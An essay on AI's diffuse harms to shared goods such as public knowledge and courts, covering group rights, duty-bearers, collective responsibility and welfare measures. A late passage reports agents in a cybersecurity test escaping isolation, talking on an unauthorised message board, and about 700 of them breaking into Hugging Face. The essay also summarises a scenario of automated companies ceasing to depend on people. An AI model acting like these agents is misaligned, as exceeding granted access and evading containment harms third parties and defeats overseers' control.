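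In *Rights and Participatory Goods*, Morauta (2005) denies that only groups can have rights to participatory goods. Logically, one man could have a right that his neighbours speak his language with him whenever he insists. Morauta grants that individual rights to bring about a participatory good may be rare, but considers conditional rights to such goods both common and important. The encyclopaedia entry suggests why people still appeal to group rights here. If one citizen alone had a right that his nation govern itself, he would have an authority over his compatriots' lives that they lacked over his. The objection to this is about equality, and the idea of a right does not rule out one person holding such a right alone.

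### Rights held jointly and rights of the group itself

"The group has a right" can mean two things. It can mean that the members hold the right jointly, as the pedestrians do, and then the right depends only on many people's interest in not being run over. It can also mean that the group itself holds the right, as a football club holds the right to its ground. A club can have interests that its members don't share as individuals. For example, it may be in the club's interest to drop a player who badly wants to stay in the team.

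Joint rights avoid the suspicion that groups are fictions, but they fit slow harms poorly. A set of people becomes a different set whenever somebody joins or leaves, so most of the people who hold a joint right to sound institutions in 2026 would not be among its holders in 2100. That may not matter much if each set wants roughly the same thing. A nation or a university can keep its identity while its members change, so it could suffer a loss spread over a century. It could perhaps also be made worse off by a technology that changes who is born, because it existed before the technology did. A citizen in 2150 who would not have been born without that technology can't claim that it made her worse off.

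Philosophers dispute whether shared interests can support a joint right. In *Group rights and shared interests*, Preda argues that where shared interests ground rights, these are better understood as rights that each member holds separately. On this view, a group can have an interest-based right only if it has an interest of its own. Waldron sees no logical difficulty in that, and in *Taking Group Rights Carefully* he allows that a community might have interests that are reason enough to put others under a duty.

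A right held by a group itself is easiest to accept when the group has rules and officers. A court system has an identifiable interest in being able to explain its rulings, but "the public", as the owner of public knowledge, has no officers and no boundary. A joint right held by individuals is therefore more plausible for public knowledge than a right of the group itself, though it depends on adding up their small interests, a step that troubled some of Raz's readers. The sceptic has not shown that shared goods have no right-holder, but every available candidate depends on a contested theory.

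### Who would owe the duty

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued most forcefully that a right requires a duty-bearer. Everyone has a duty from the start not to assault others, so if a stranger hits a man and runs away, somebody has violated the man's right even if the police never find out who. (The sceptic's word "identified" is therefore too strong, since an anonymous forger has a duty too.) O'Neill thinks a right to food or medical care is different. Until an institution gives particular people the job of providing food, a hungry man can't say who has failed him. O'Neill concludes that he does not yet have a right, because he has no one to claim it from.

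A right to reliable public knowledge looks much more like the hungry man's case than like the assault.

One reply draws on Henry Shue, who argued that every basic right involves duties to avoid depriving people of something, to protect them from others who would, and to help those who have lost it. Phillips (2020), in *The Structure of Human Rights*, calls this the Multiple Duty View and notes that human rights bodies commonly accept it. Protection against assault takes police and courts, so even the right that O'Neill finds unproblematic depends partly on institutions. Waldron, in *Rights and human rights*, makes a similar point about the right against torture, which binds anyone in a position to torture but may also give others duties to investigate allegations or to organise police training that makes torture less likely.

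O'Neill can accept all this and still insist on a difference, because a man attacked in the street knows that his attacker wronged him even if there is no police force. But Shue's division of duties is useful for shared goods because it allows a duty to protect public knowledge even where no individual contributor had a duty to hold back. A government might owe its citizens rules on labelling synthetic recordings, although the people who made lawful, labelled or joking ones had no duty to citizens not to make them.

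James Nickel holds that the duties arising from a person's human rights fall first on her own government, while other governments, international bodies and individuals have supporting duties. John Tasioulas rejects O'Neill's condition more directly, arguing that an interest can be weighty enough to justify duties before anyone has settled who must do what. If villagers find an abandoned baby, it has a right to care before they agree on who will take it in.

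Tasioulas's reply works well for the baby because any of the villagers could look after it and they can divide the task by nightfall. It is less convincing for English Wikipedia, which has readers in almost every country and no government with a special duty to keep it healthy. A national court system is an easier case, since the state that runs it is the obvious duty-bearer. O'Neill's objection therefore fails for many institutions but keeps much of its force for knowledge that crosses borders. (Whether companies or whole industries can owe duties as groups is a separate dispute.)

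### The foundations that rights depend on

The legal scholar Karen Yeung asks what would happen to existing rights without shared goods, rather than whether anyone has a right to those goods. She wrote *Responsibility and AI* (Yeung, 2019) for the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. An earlier draft of the study, which the Council circulated the year before (Council of Europe, 2018), argues that people can exercise rights only in a society where they make their own choices and hold one another responsible for them. Many AI systems together might damage these conditions over time, even if no single system violated anyone's rights. Yeung calls these conditions the "moral and democratic commons".

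One of Yeung's illustrations is Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose inhabitants are orderly and apparently happy but have no meaningful rights, because technology has already shaped what they think and want. A less extreme illustration comes from the legal scholar Julie Cohen, whose work Yeung draws on. Lawyers could assume that nobody could watch everyone at once. Much of the freedom to gather or protest relied on that physical limit, which no law had to guarantee. If AI removes the limit, people will have less of that freedom even though the text of the right hasn't changed.

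The rights view could be extended to shared goods. If a person has a right to a fair trial, and fair trials need judges who can explain their decisions, she seems to have a right to a legal system that keeps such judges. Shue argued similarly that people need physical security and subsistence to enjoy any other right. Shany (2025), in *Is it time to reconsider our human rights*, likewise suggests that we consider protecting new needs and interests as human rights in response to new AI systems.

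Yeung is more doubtful about new rights. For example, she finds a proposed right to meaningful human contact attractive but unlikely to stop a whole society from becoming dehumanised. She attributes this to rights-based approaches themselves, which deal poorly with harms that people experience mainly as a society. She wants a new vocabulary of rights, together with institutions that monitor the health of the foundations.

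Her argument is best understood as basing the state's duty on rights without giving any individual a claim to its performance. The state must look after the foundations because everyone's rights depend on them, but in Hohfeld's terms this duty has no matching claim. This is a large but sensible concession to the sceptic. The alternative, a personal right to every condition on which one's rights depend, fails when damage comes in small steps. If a court system becomes 1% worse at explaining its rulings, hardly anyone's trial goes from fair to unfair.

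The argument is also only a rough guide to severity. The complete collapse of the foundations would be worse than almost any list of individual rights violations, since it would make all of those rights worthless. But a slight erosion is not necessarily worse than a single wrongful imprisonment, and Yeung offers no way to compare the two.

### Climate change as a test

Climate change raises most of the same difficulties. Everyone contributes to it, no single emission is decisive, and the damage extends to people not yet born. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women and four individual women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their government was doing too little about climate change. The court ruled for the association, holding that the right to respect for private and family life includes a right to effective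 protection by the state from the serious effects of climate change. It found that Switzerland had violated this right, partly by failing to set a carbon budget or otherwise quantify its emission limits.

The judgment largely answers the sceptic's objection about duty-bearers. Switzerland argued that its emissions were a tiny part of the world's. The court replied that each state is responsible for its own share and can't avoid that responsibility by pointing to other states. The women needed to show only that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", not that better Swiss policy would have prevented it. The same reasoning would apply to a state that left AI companies unregulated and blamed the global market.

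The court was much more cautious about who holds the right. The European Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that anyone may bring in the public interest, so applicants must normally be victims themselves. Almost everyone is a victim of climate change to some degree. If the court had accepted them all, judges would have been supervising general climate policy, and if it had accepted hardly any, even obvious government failures would have escaped review. It therefore required individuals to show both intense exposure and a pressing need for personal protection. It described this threshold as especially high, and none of the four women met it.

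An association faces a different test. It must be lawfully established, dedicated to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and genuinely qualified to represent people who face specific threats to their lives, health or well-being. It does not have to show that any of those people would individually qualify as a victim. Sefkow-Werner (2025) observes in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* that the court set a high bar for individuals but applied mostly formal criteria to the association. The court thus found a violation even though none of the individual applicants counted as a victim, the closest it has come to recognising a right that people hold together.

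The court did not recognise a right to the climate itself. The association spoke for people whose health and lives were at risk, and the court repeated that no article of the Convention protects the environment as such. It also ruled out complaints about a general deterioration in living conditions that ignore the effect on particular people or groups. An association of readers suing over the decline of public knowledge would probably fail for that reason, and one suing over the narrowing of science would certainly face difficulty. An association of benefit claimants whose payments depended on unexplained automated decisions would have a better chance, because its members could describe how the decisions had affected them.

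Climate litigants also had advantages that AI litigants lack. Switzerland did not dispute the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and had committed by treaty to cut emissions. Researchers still disagree about how much AI has damaged public knowledge, and no treaty sets a target for limiting that damage. Even for climate cases, questions about the judgment's exact impact remained unanswered more than a year later, according to *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law*.

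### Rights to information, participation and review

Environmental law has another way to address harms without an identifiable victim. The Aarhus Convention, which European and other states began signing in 1998, gives people rights over how public bodies make environmental decisions. Anyone may ask an authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The public may comment on projects that could affect the environment, and the authority must take the comments into account and explain its decision. People may also challenge decisions that break these rules or other environmental law. According to Smuha, people can use these rights without proving that they have suffered harm.

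Smuha proposes the same for AI. Suppose a benefits agency wants software to help decide claims. Before buying it, the agency would have to assess the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the assessment and invite comments. Independent auditors could examine the system in use, and any member of the public could go to court if the agency skipped a step. Smuha also wants public enforcement, so that protection does not depend on someone suing, and a monitoring body modelled on the European Environment Agency to track slow effects that no single assessment would reveal.

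These rights avoid both halves of the sceptical argument because they are rights to see a document rather than rights to the shared good itself. The agency owes the document to whoever asks for it, and that person's interest in seeing it is enough to justify the small burden of sending it. Even a will theorist can accept these rights, since a resident who decides not to ask gives up nothing that belongs to her neighbours.

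Procedural rights have worked imperfectly for the environment. In 2017, the UN committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention concluded that the European Union did not fully comply with the convention's rules on access to justice. Smuha acknowledges that damage to the rule of law is hard to measure, although existing indices divide the rule of law into parts that a monitoring body could track. She criticised the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act because it gave the public no right to complain to regulators. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets people report suspected breaches to a national authority, but that right is narrower than a right to take part in the decision.

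Most of these rights also apply only to public decisions. Smuha suggests extending them to private platforms that have become part of the public sphere, which would cover a social network's choice of algorithm. Even then, they would not cover a million programmers who each decide to ask a chatbot, because those decisions involve no proposal to publish or meeting to attend.

A procedural right protects people's chance to find out about a decision, object to it and have a court check that the authority followed the rules. It does not guarantee the shared good. The benefits agency could buy the software without violating any procedural right if it published an honest assessment, read every objection and gave its reasons, even if the assessment warned that within ten years none of its staff would be able to explain a ruling. A second agency would violate a procedural right if it forgot to publish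 its assessment of a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. A third would commit the same violation if it forgot to publish its assessment of software that decides 50,000 claims a year. Counting violations would rank the chatbot and the claims software equally and leave out the first agency.

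## Who is responsible when many contribute

An agency that publishes an honest warning about new software and then buys it anyway violates nobody's procedural rights. It may still be responsible for the damage, but "responsible" can mean several things. Suppose a two-year-old turns on a bath tap and floods the flat below. The child caused the flood but is too young to deserve blame for it. Her parents may be liable, meaning the law makes them pay for the ceiling. A neighbour with a spare key who hears the water running ought to go in and turn off the tap, although she did not cause the flood and owes nobody money for it.

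Someone can therefore have a duty to address a harm even when nobody is to blame for it. The narrowing of science may be nobody's fault, since scientists are free to choose their tools, but research funders could still have a duty to pay for work on questions with poor data.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows Feinberg in defining blame as causing a harm and being at fault, where fault ranges from malice to carelessness. Liability, however, can fall on people who did nothing wrong. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents as models for compensating victims of AI without making them prove fault. Such schemes work best when administrators can identify the victims and measure their losses, so they are least suited to slow, diffuse harms. A fund could pay a patient whom a medical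 chatbot misled, but its administrators could not identify whom to pay for the narrowing of science.

Finding out who is responsible does not ensure that anyone repairs the damage. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used a language model to classify what happened after 1,060 AI incidents. In 47% of them, somebody took a step towards establishing responsibility, such as an audit, but only 15% involved any remedy and 6% mentioned compensation. The records come mostly from news reports, which miss some private settlements but also the harms that nobody notices.

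### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980 while writing about government officials. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) argues that investigators who face this problem in large organisations give up too early. On the standard view, a person is responsible for an outcome if her act or omission helped to cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials often avoid responsibility under these criteria by making excuses that Thompson thinks we should reject.

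An official can't excuse herself by saying that somebody else would have done the same, because that excuse would also clear anyone who replaced her, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is often a poor excuse too. An oil executive can be responsible for an accident without foreseeing that a particular crew would skip a particular test, if she should have known that crews under pressure to finish quickly take risks with safety. Responsibility is also easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but somebody may have decided to drill without the usual precautions.

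Even when everyone gets a fair share of the blame, the shares may add up to much less than the damage. Thompson therefore wants organisations to put named people in charge of finding and correcting flaws in their structure. These overseers should be independent but know the organisation well, which is difficult because the best information often comes from friends inside it. If a flaw they should have corrected causes another disaster, it will be clear whom to blame. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended changes to several agencies but deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Thompson thinks this made its report less useful to later officials.

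In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems, which Cooper and colleagues think AI has strengthened. One is the problem of many hands. The other three are that developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies use licence terms to avoid liability for products they own. Those three mostly protect people who may be at fault. Many hands is a deeper problem, because there may be nobody whose fault comes close to matching the harm.

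### Machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines fails when they can learn. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. She misses a meeting, and her company loses a lot of money. Nobody operated the lift badly. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Some errors are also unavoidable in a machine that learns by trial and error. He concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible for the delay.

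In a footnote, however, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This concession covers many cases, because a company that can't predict a particular error can often predict errors of that kind, and Thompson's oil executive didn't need to know more than that.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the responsibility gap a mirage. It argues that a machine cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate the machine. But this does not follow for blame. A falling branch cannot bear responsibility either, and sometimes nobody is to blame for the harm it causes.

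Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies created gaps in blame long before machines could learn. They also describe three gaps unrelated to punishment. A doctor who relies on AI may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient, a public agency may be unable to explain its decisions to citizens, and engineers may not recognise their duty to prevent harm. A law that made the lift's manufacturer pay for every delay would compensate the executive's company but would not address these three gaps.

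AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could make it harder to find a person responsible for a harm. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes agents that create further agents, so the chain of accountability is never settled. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests giving some agents legal personhood if no person or company is answerable for them. An agent with its own money could then pay compensation, which would help with liability but would not resolve who is to blame.

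### Votes that leave nobody responsible

A responsibility void occurs when several people's actions produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, set three conditions for being responsible for an outcome. A person must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong, her conduct must have contributed to the outcome, and she must have had a reasonable way to avoid contributing, or at least to make her contribution less likely. A void arises when nobody involved meets all three.

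Cases in which no one is responsible are rarer than they look. Suppose a three-member board votes 3–0 for a harmful policy, and each member says that it would have passed without her vote. Braham and van Hees count an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Two votes were enough to pass the policy and one was not, so each vote was a necessary part of a sufficient pair, and therefore a cause. Each member could have voted no, so all three are responsible.

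The philosopher Philip Pettit raises a harder puzzle. Suppose a hospital panel votes separately on whether some diagnostic software is accurate, affordable and secure, and the hospital buys it if all three votes pass.

| | Accurate? | Affordable? | Secure? | Wants to buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asha** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Beth** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Chen** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
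| **Result** | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | The hospital buys it |

The hospital buys software that every member of the panel thinks it should not buy. Pettit concludes that no member is responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that Asha could have stopped the purchase by voting no on affordability, where her vote was decisive, and that Beth and Chen had similar options. There is a responsibility void only if it was unreasonable to expect them to vote against their honest opinions. Requiring members to answer each question truthfully can therefore create a void that allowing tactical voting would avoid.

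Voids can also arise when everybody has good evidence for a false belief, so nobody has reason to think a different choice would help. Another possible cause is a failure to coordinate. If two friends forget to say which of two cafés to meet at and go to different ones, neither had an option less likely to fail. Braham and van Hees cite the economist Samuel Bowles on Indian farmers whose failure to coordinate helps keep them poor. The farmers would all do better if they sowed earlier, but birds would eat the seeds of anyone who did so alone.

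Braham and van Hees prove that, unless one person can dictate the result, no procedure can both rule out responsibility voids and ensure that everyone responsible for any part of an outcome is responsible for the same parts. In their example, a hiring committee splits evenly between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist but not for the hiring of a man. The reverse is true of Charlie's supporter, and only the chair is responsible for both. Braham and van Hees would rather accept this unevenness than allow voids. Similarly, an engineer who tunes an AI feed to hold attention and an executive who ignores complaints about it may be responsible for different aspects of the same loss.

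### When every firm acts lawfully

Kommerskollegium's April 2026 analysis is about damage that builds up from lawful design choices. In one of its examples, people who search for remedies start to see more posts that link common symptoms to particular brands or detox products, and fewer posts from scientific sources. Suppose ten competing platforms each keep any small ranking change that holds users' attention, and each change reduces medical sources' remaining views by 2%. Nobody would notice one such change. After twenty, medical sources have lost about a third of their views (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), although no platform has broken a rule or published a false claim.

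The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess risks to society, but Kommerskollegium finds no enforceable threshold at which slow, lawful damage would trigger action. It writes that "societal risks have no single regulatory owner". It also acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how much filtered feeds affect society, so the case shows how such a harm could arise but doesn't establish that it has happened on this scale.

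Philosophers offer at least four ways to find someone responsible. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what they do together if they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference each person makes. More than a thousand Allied bombers attacked Dresden in February 1945, so a single crew could truthfully say that the city would have burned without its bombs. Kutz holds the crew accountable because it intentionally joined the raid, so he need not decide whether a tiny contribution does harm by itself. By the same reasoning, an engineer who makes one of the twenty changes shares responsibility for what her platform does.

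But the ten platforms are rivals with no shared project. Kutz tries to cover such cases, including pollution, by appealing to looser ties such as a shared way of life. This stretches complicity so far that it could include almost anyone who scrolls through a feed.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue instead that a group can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can form a judgment about its options, and controls which of them it takes. The hospital panel could therefore be responsible for a purchase that all its members opposed. A platform's board can review all twenty changes together, even if each engineer saw only one, so the platform can be responsible for what its users lost.

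Thompson objects to holding only organisations responsible. A fine ultimately falls on individuals, and blaming the platform as a whole does not distinguish the executive who ignored the problem from the employee who complained about it. He would accept the fine but also pursue the executive. Holding organisations responsible has another limit in this case. Each of the ten platforms could answer for its own feed, but they have no common board, so no group agent could answer for the overall effect on public knowledge.

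People who are not organised into a group that can act may have a duty to form one. In 1970, Virginia Held described three strangers who find a man trapped and bleeding in a collapsed building. They can't agree on how to free him, and he dies. Held thought the strangers could be responsible for failing to organise themselves, even if none of them could have saved him alone. In *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, Collins distinguishes diffuse collectives, such as drivers stuck in the same traffic, from those with a shared aim, such as people on a protest march, and those that are agents, such as companies. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), she argued that a collection of people who cannot decide anything together has no duties of its own, but its members may each have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act.

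On this view, each platform should help to set up a body that could, for example, guarantee medical sources a minimum share of views. But organising is itself a joint task. A platform that moves first may lose users while the others wait, and each can say that its effort would be wasted unless the rest joined in. Competition law may also restrict what rivals can agree. A regulator could solve both problems by calling the platforms together, but somebody would first have to give it that job.

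In Iris Marion Young's social connection model, people can share responsibility for an injustice even if none of them is to blame. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness after a developer buys her building. Sandy can find nothing affordable near her work and settles for a small flat about forty-five minutes' drive away, but she can't pay the deposit of three months' rent. The landlords and estate agents she deals with follow the rules, and some are kind to her. Young calls her situation a structural injustice. This exists when social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination (being subject to a power they cannot control) or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while enabling others to dominate or giving them a wide range of opportunities. Under Young's model, everyone whose actions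 contribute to such processes shares a responsibility to work with others to change them.

Young gives four criteria for deciding what each person should do. The platforms have the most *power* to change the feeds' ranking. Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also rated developers and governments as highly responsible for most AI risks. Advertisers who profit from the attention have *privilege*, so they can give something up without serious hardship. Patients who need sound advice have the strongest *interest* in change, so even the victims have some responsibility. Medical associations have *collective ability* because they are already organised and could act soon.

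These criteria do not specify how to weigh power against privilege, or how much any advertiser should give up. Martha Nussbaum raised a more basic objection in her foreword to the book. If people have a duty to fix an injustice and ignore it for ten years, they are surely to blame for those ten years, so a theory of responsibility cannot be purely forward-looking. The objection is convincing, but it leaves most of Young's approach intact. A platform could be blameless when its rankings began to drift but become responsible for a wrong of its own once it knew about the harm and refused to join others in dealing with it.

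Young's definition also leaves out some harms attributed to AI. If medical sources become equally less visible to everyone, and nobody gains power or opportunity from it, the result may be a structural harm but it is not a structural injustice. The definition fits better if people who can't afford a doctor lose the advice they depend on while the platforms grow richer.

### Seven hundred agents and one company

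In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort AI's risks to society by who is accountable for them. They ask a series of questions about a technology's creators and stop at the first "no".

| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect a major effect on society? | Bigger than expected |
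| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation |

If every answer is yes, the risk is state weaponisation. Their example of diffusion is the 2010 flash crash, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Even in this case, US prosecutors linked the crash to fake orders placed by Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation.

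Critch and Russell also tell a fictional story about a "production web". Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, until a group of fully automated companies can supply one another with everything they need. These companies no longer depend on people, and they gradually use up farmland and drinking water. They compare the problem to lead in food, which can do slow damage even when the amount in any one meal is too small to notice. Food regulators can deal with this because they look beyond the single meal, and Critch and Russell want an institution to monitor how algorithms interact across the world economy.

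The sorting helps decide where to intervene, but it depends heavily on who created the technology. ChatGPT's part in the decline of Stack Overflow would not count as diffusion because one company made ChatGPT, even though millions of programmers contributed by asking their questions elsewhere.

It does give a sensible answer when many machines belong to one company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It might be hard to work out what each agent contributed, but Hugging Face was clearly the victim, and OpenAI had built the agents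 and was running the test.

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI might reply, as the manufacturer of Matthias's lift could, that it did not predict what these particular agents would do. By Thompson's standard, OpenAI would still be responsible if it should have expected an escape of this kind. Whatever the court decides about fault, OpenAI had the power to stop the test and improve its safeguards, so it had a duty to act. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 customers who had each given a harmless instruction, Hugging Face would still have been the victim, but deciding whom to sue would have been much harder.

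## Measuring the harm as lost welfare

A welfare view ranks harms only by how much worse they make people's lives, so ranking them doesn't require identifying a culprit. Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage whether the 700 agents belonged to one company or to 700 customers. The victims don't have to be identified either, as long as someone can estimate how many people lose something and how much. An auditor can count a hundred lost interviews without knowing which hundred women the biased hiring tool turned away.

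### Adding up welfare over people and time

Write w for one person's welfare in one year. Total expected welfare is

W = E[Σₜ dᵗ Σᵢ wᵢₜ],

and the harm is W at the baseline minus W with the technology. The inner sum adds up the welfare of everyone (i) alive in a given year, and the outer sum adds up the years (t). The factor d sets how much later years count. At d = 1, a loss in 2126 matters as much as the same loss today, while at d = 0.97 it matters only about 5% as much. E takes the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

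Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use a sum of this kind. They take a society's output in every future year, subtract any damage from a technology such as AI, and discount the result. The damage might come from mass unemployment, cyberattacks or disinformation that harms democracy, and it all counts as lost output, regardless of who caused or bore it. They assume that people discount the future faster than the new technology grows, because otherwise the sum could be infinite.

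The formula compares two totals and doesn't match people up between them. It can therefore count slow damage to institutions even if that damage also changes who is born. A citizen living with corrupt courts in 2150 appears in one total, and somebody else, living with better courts, appears in the other. The drawback is that a larger population of worse-off people may score higher than a smaller, happier one.

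Suppose AI-written pages make web searches less reliable, and a billion people each waste one extra hour a year checking what they read. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Suppose also that a fault in medical software kills 3,000 people, each of whom would have lived another 40 good years, so the deaths cost 120,000 years. If a wasted hour is as bad as a lost hour of life, the two harms are almost equal after one year, and the search problem is worse by the end of the second. If a wasted hour is only a tenth as bad, the search problem takes eleven years to overtake the deaths. (Some philosophers deny that small losses to many people can ever add up to outweigh a death.)

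The ranking depends heavily on how bad an hour of checking is, which is hard to know. Economists usually estimate this kind of harm by asking what people would pay to avoid it.

### Putting a price on a shared good

When people share a good, they all get the same amount of it, so its value is the sum of what each would pay to keep it. Researchers can also ask how much money people would accept to lose it. The second question suits losses better because it starts from what people already have, but the answers are often much higher than what people would pay.

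Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, tried to measure the welfare people get from free digital goods. They asked each person in a representative sample of American Facebook users one question, whether to keep Facebook or give it up for a month in return for a stated sum between $1 and $1,000. To encourage honest answers, they carried out the choice of one respondent in 200, and paid those who had agreed to leave only after checking that they had stayed off the site. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, though the samples were too small to show that the value had fallen.

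A larger survey, with no real payments, asked people how much money they would want in return for giving up whole categories of online services for a year. In 2017, the median respondent wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines, $8,414 for email and $322 for social media. Many people need search and email for their jobs, which may explain why those two figures are so high.

People valued Wikipedia much less. When they compared different kinds of losses, they ranked a year without it as less bad than earning one dollar less. But the question was about losing their own access while everyone else kept theirs. A woman in that position would still get much of Wikipedia's benefit, because she could ask a friend to look something up, and her doctor, her children's teachers and the reporters she reads could still use it. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, a good's value to its user may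 differ from its value to society.

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to AI chatbots, again without real payments. In March 2026, American users wanted an average of $124.50 to give up all chatbots for a month, but the median was about $11, because a minority valued them very highly. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, also titled *What is generative AI worth?*, the total had reached $183 billion by July, although the value per user had fallen since March.

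The study leaves out effects on other people and on society, such as lost expertise or changes in the pace of science. To cancel out the $172 billion, those effects would have to cost about $835 a year for every American aged 18 to 64. Nothing in the evidence on forums or encyclopaedias comes close to establishing a loss of that size. But nobody has measured most of these losses, so we can't conclude from the $172 billion that AI's overall effect is positive.

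All these figures are in dollars, which measure welfare imperfectly. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar adds ten times as much welfare for someone earning $20,000 a year as for someone earning $200,000. Adding up dollars without adjusting for this gives too much weight to what rich people want.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

A person may value a product highly and still wish it had never existed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this on TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) and described the results for policymakers in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). More than 1,000 American college students said how much money they would want, or would pay, for various four-week breaks from each platform. The researchers told them that some of these choices might be carried out.

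| Four-week break | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| **User leaves alone** | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| **User leaves, and other participants are asked to leave too** | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| **All participants on campus leave (users' answers)** | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| **All participants on campus leave (non-users included)** | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

On the usual measure, four weeks of TikTok is worth $55 to the average user. But the same user would pay $24 for the whole campus to go without it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressed to use a product because others do, even though they would prefer it did not exist.

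A made-up example shows how both answers can be sincere. A student's welfare is 100 if nobody uses TikTok, 60 if everyone except her uses it, and 85 if she uses it too. Once the others have joined, she gains 25 by joining them, so she would want at least 25 in compensation to leave alone. She would also give up as much as 15 for everyone to leave, because that would raise her welfare from 85 to 100. The survey question about leaving alone measures the 25 she regains by using TikTok, but not the 40 she lost when the others joined.

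Users who stayed on a platform they wished did not exist gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Among these users, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok named it. By comparison, only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without a maps app.

The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the participants were all students, who may worry more than older people about what their friends are doing. Some may also have wanted a break rather than abolition, since 60% of TikTok users would have paid for the campus-wide break but only 33% preferred a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46% would have paid for the break and 57% preferred a world without it.

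Individual valuations can therefore mislead in either direction. They overstate TikTok's value to the campus as a whole because they omit the harm each user does to everyone else, and they probably understate Wikipedia's value because they omit the benefits of other people's use. Both errors come from holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, even though that behaviour changes when a shared good decays.

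The chatbot survey has the same weakness, because it asked people about giving up AI tools while everyone else kept theirs. A job applicant might want $100 to stop using a chatbot for her cover letters while her rivals kept using theirs, and still prefer that none of them had one. Researchers could ask her about both cases, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with TikTok. They couldn't make the same question realistic for courts, because they can't suspend the legal system for four weeks.

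### Losses that are hard to reverse

Suppose a ministry can let AI decide benefit claims. Using the system now gains 10 units of welfare. In the next period, it is equally likely to bring another gain of 10 or a loss of 30, and the ministry will learn which before that period begins.

| Choice now | This period | Next period, if good | Next period, if bad | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Act irreversibly** | 10 | 10 | −30 | 0 |
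| **Wait, then decide** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| **Act reversibly** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

If the ministry adopts the system irreversibly, its expected total is 10 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 30 = 0. If it waits, it misses the first gain but adopts the system only if the news is good, so its expected total is ½ × 10 = 5. If it can switch the system off, it gets the first gain and avoids the loss.

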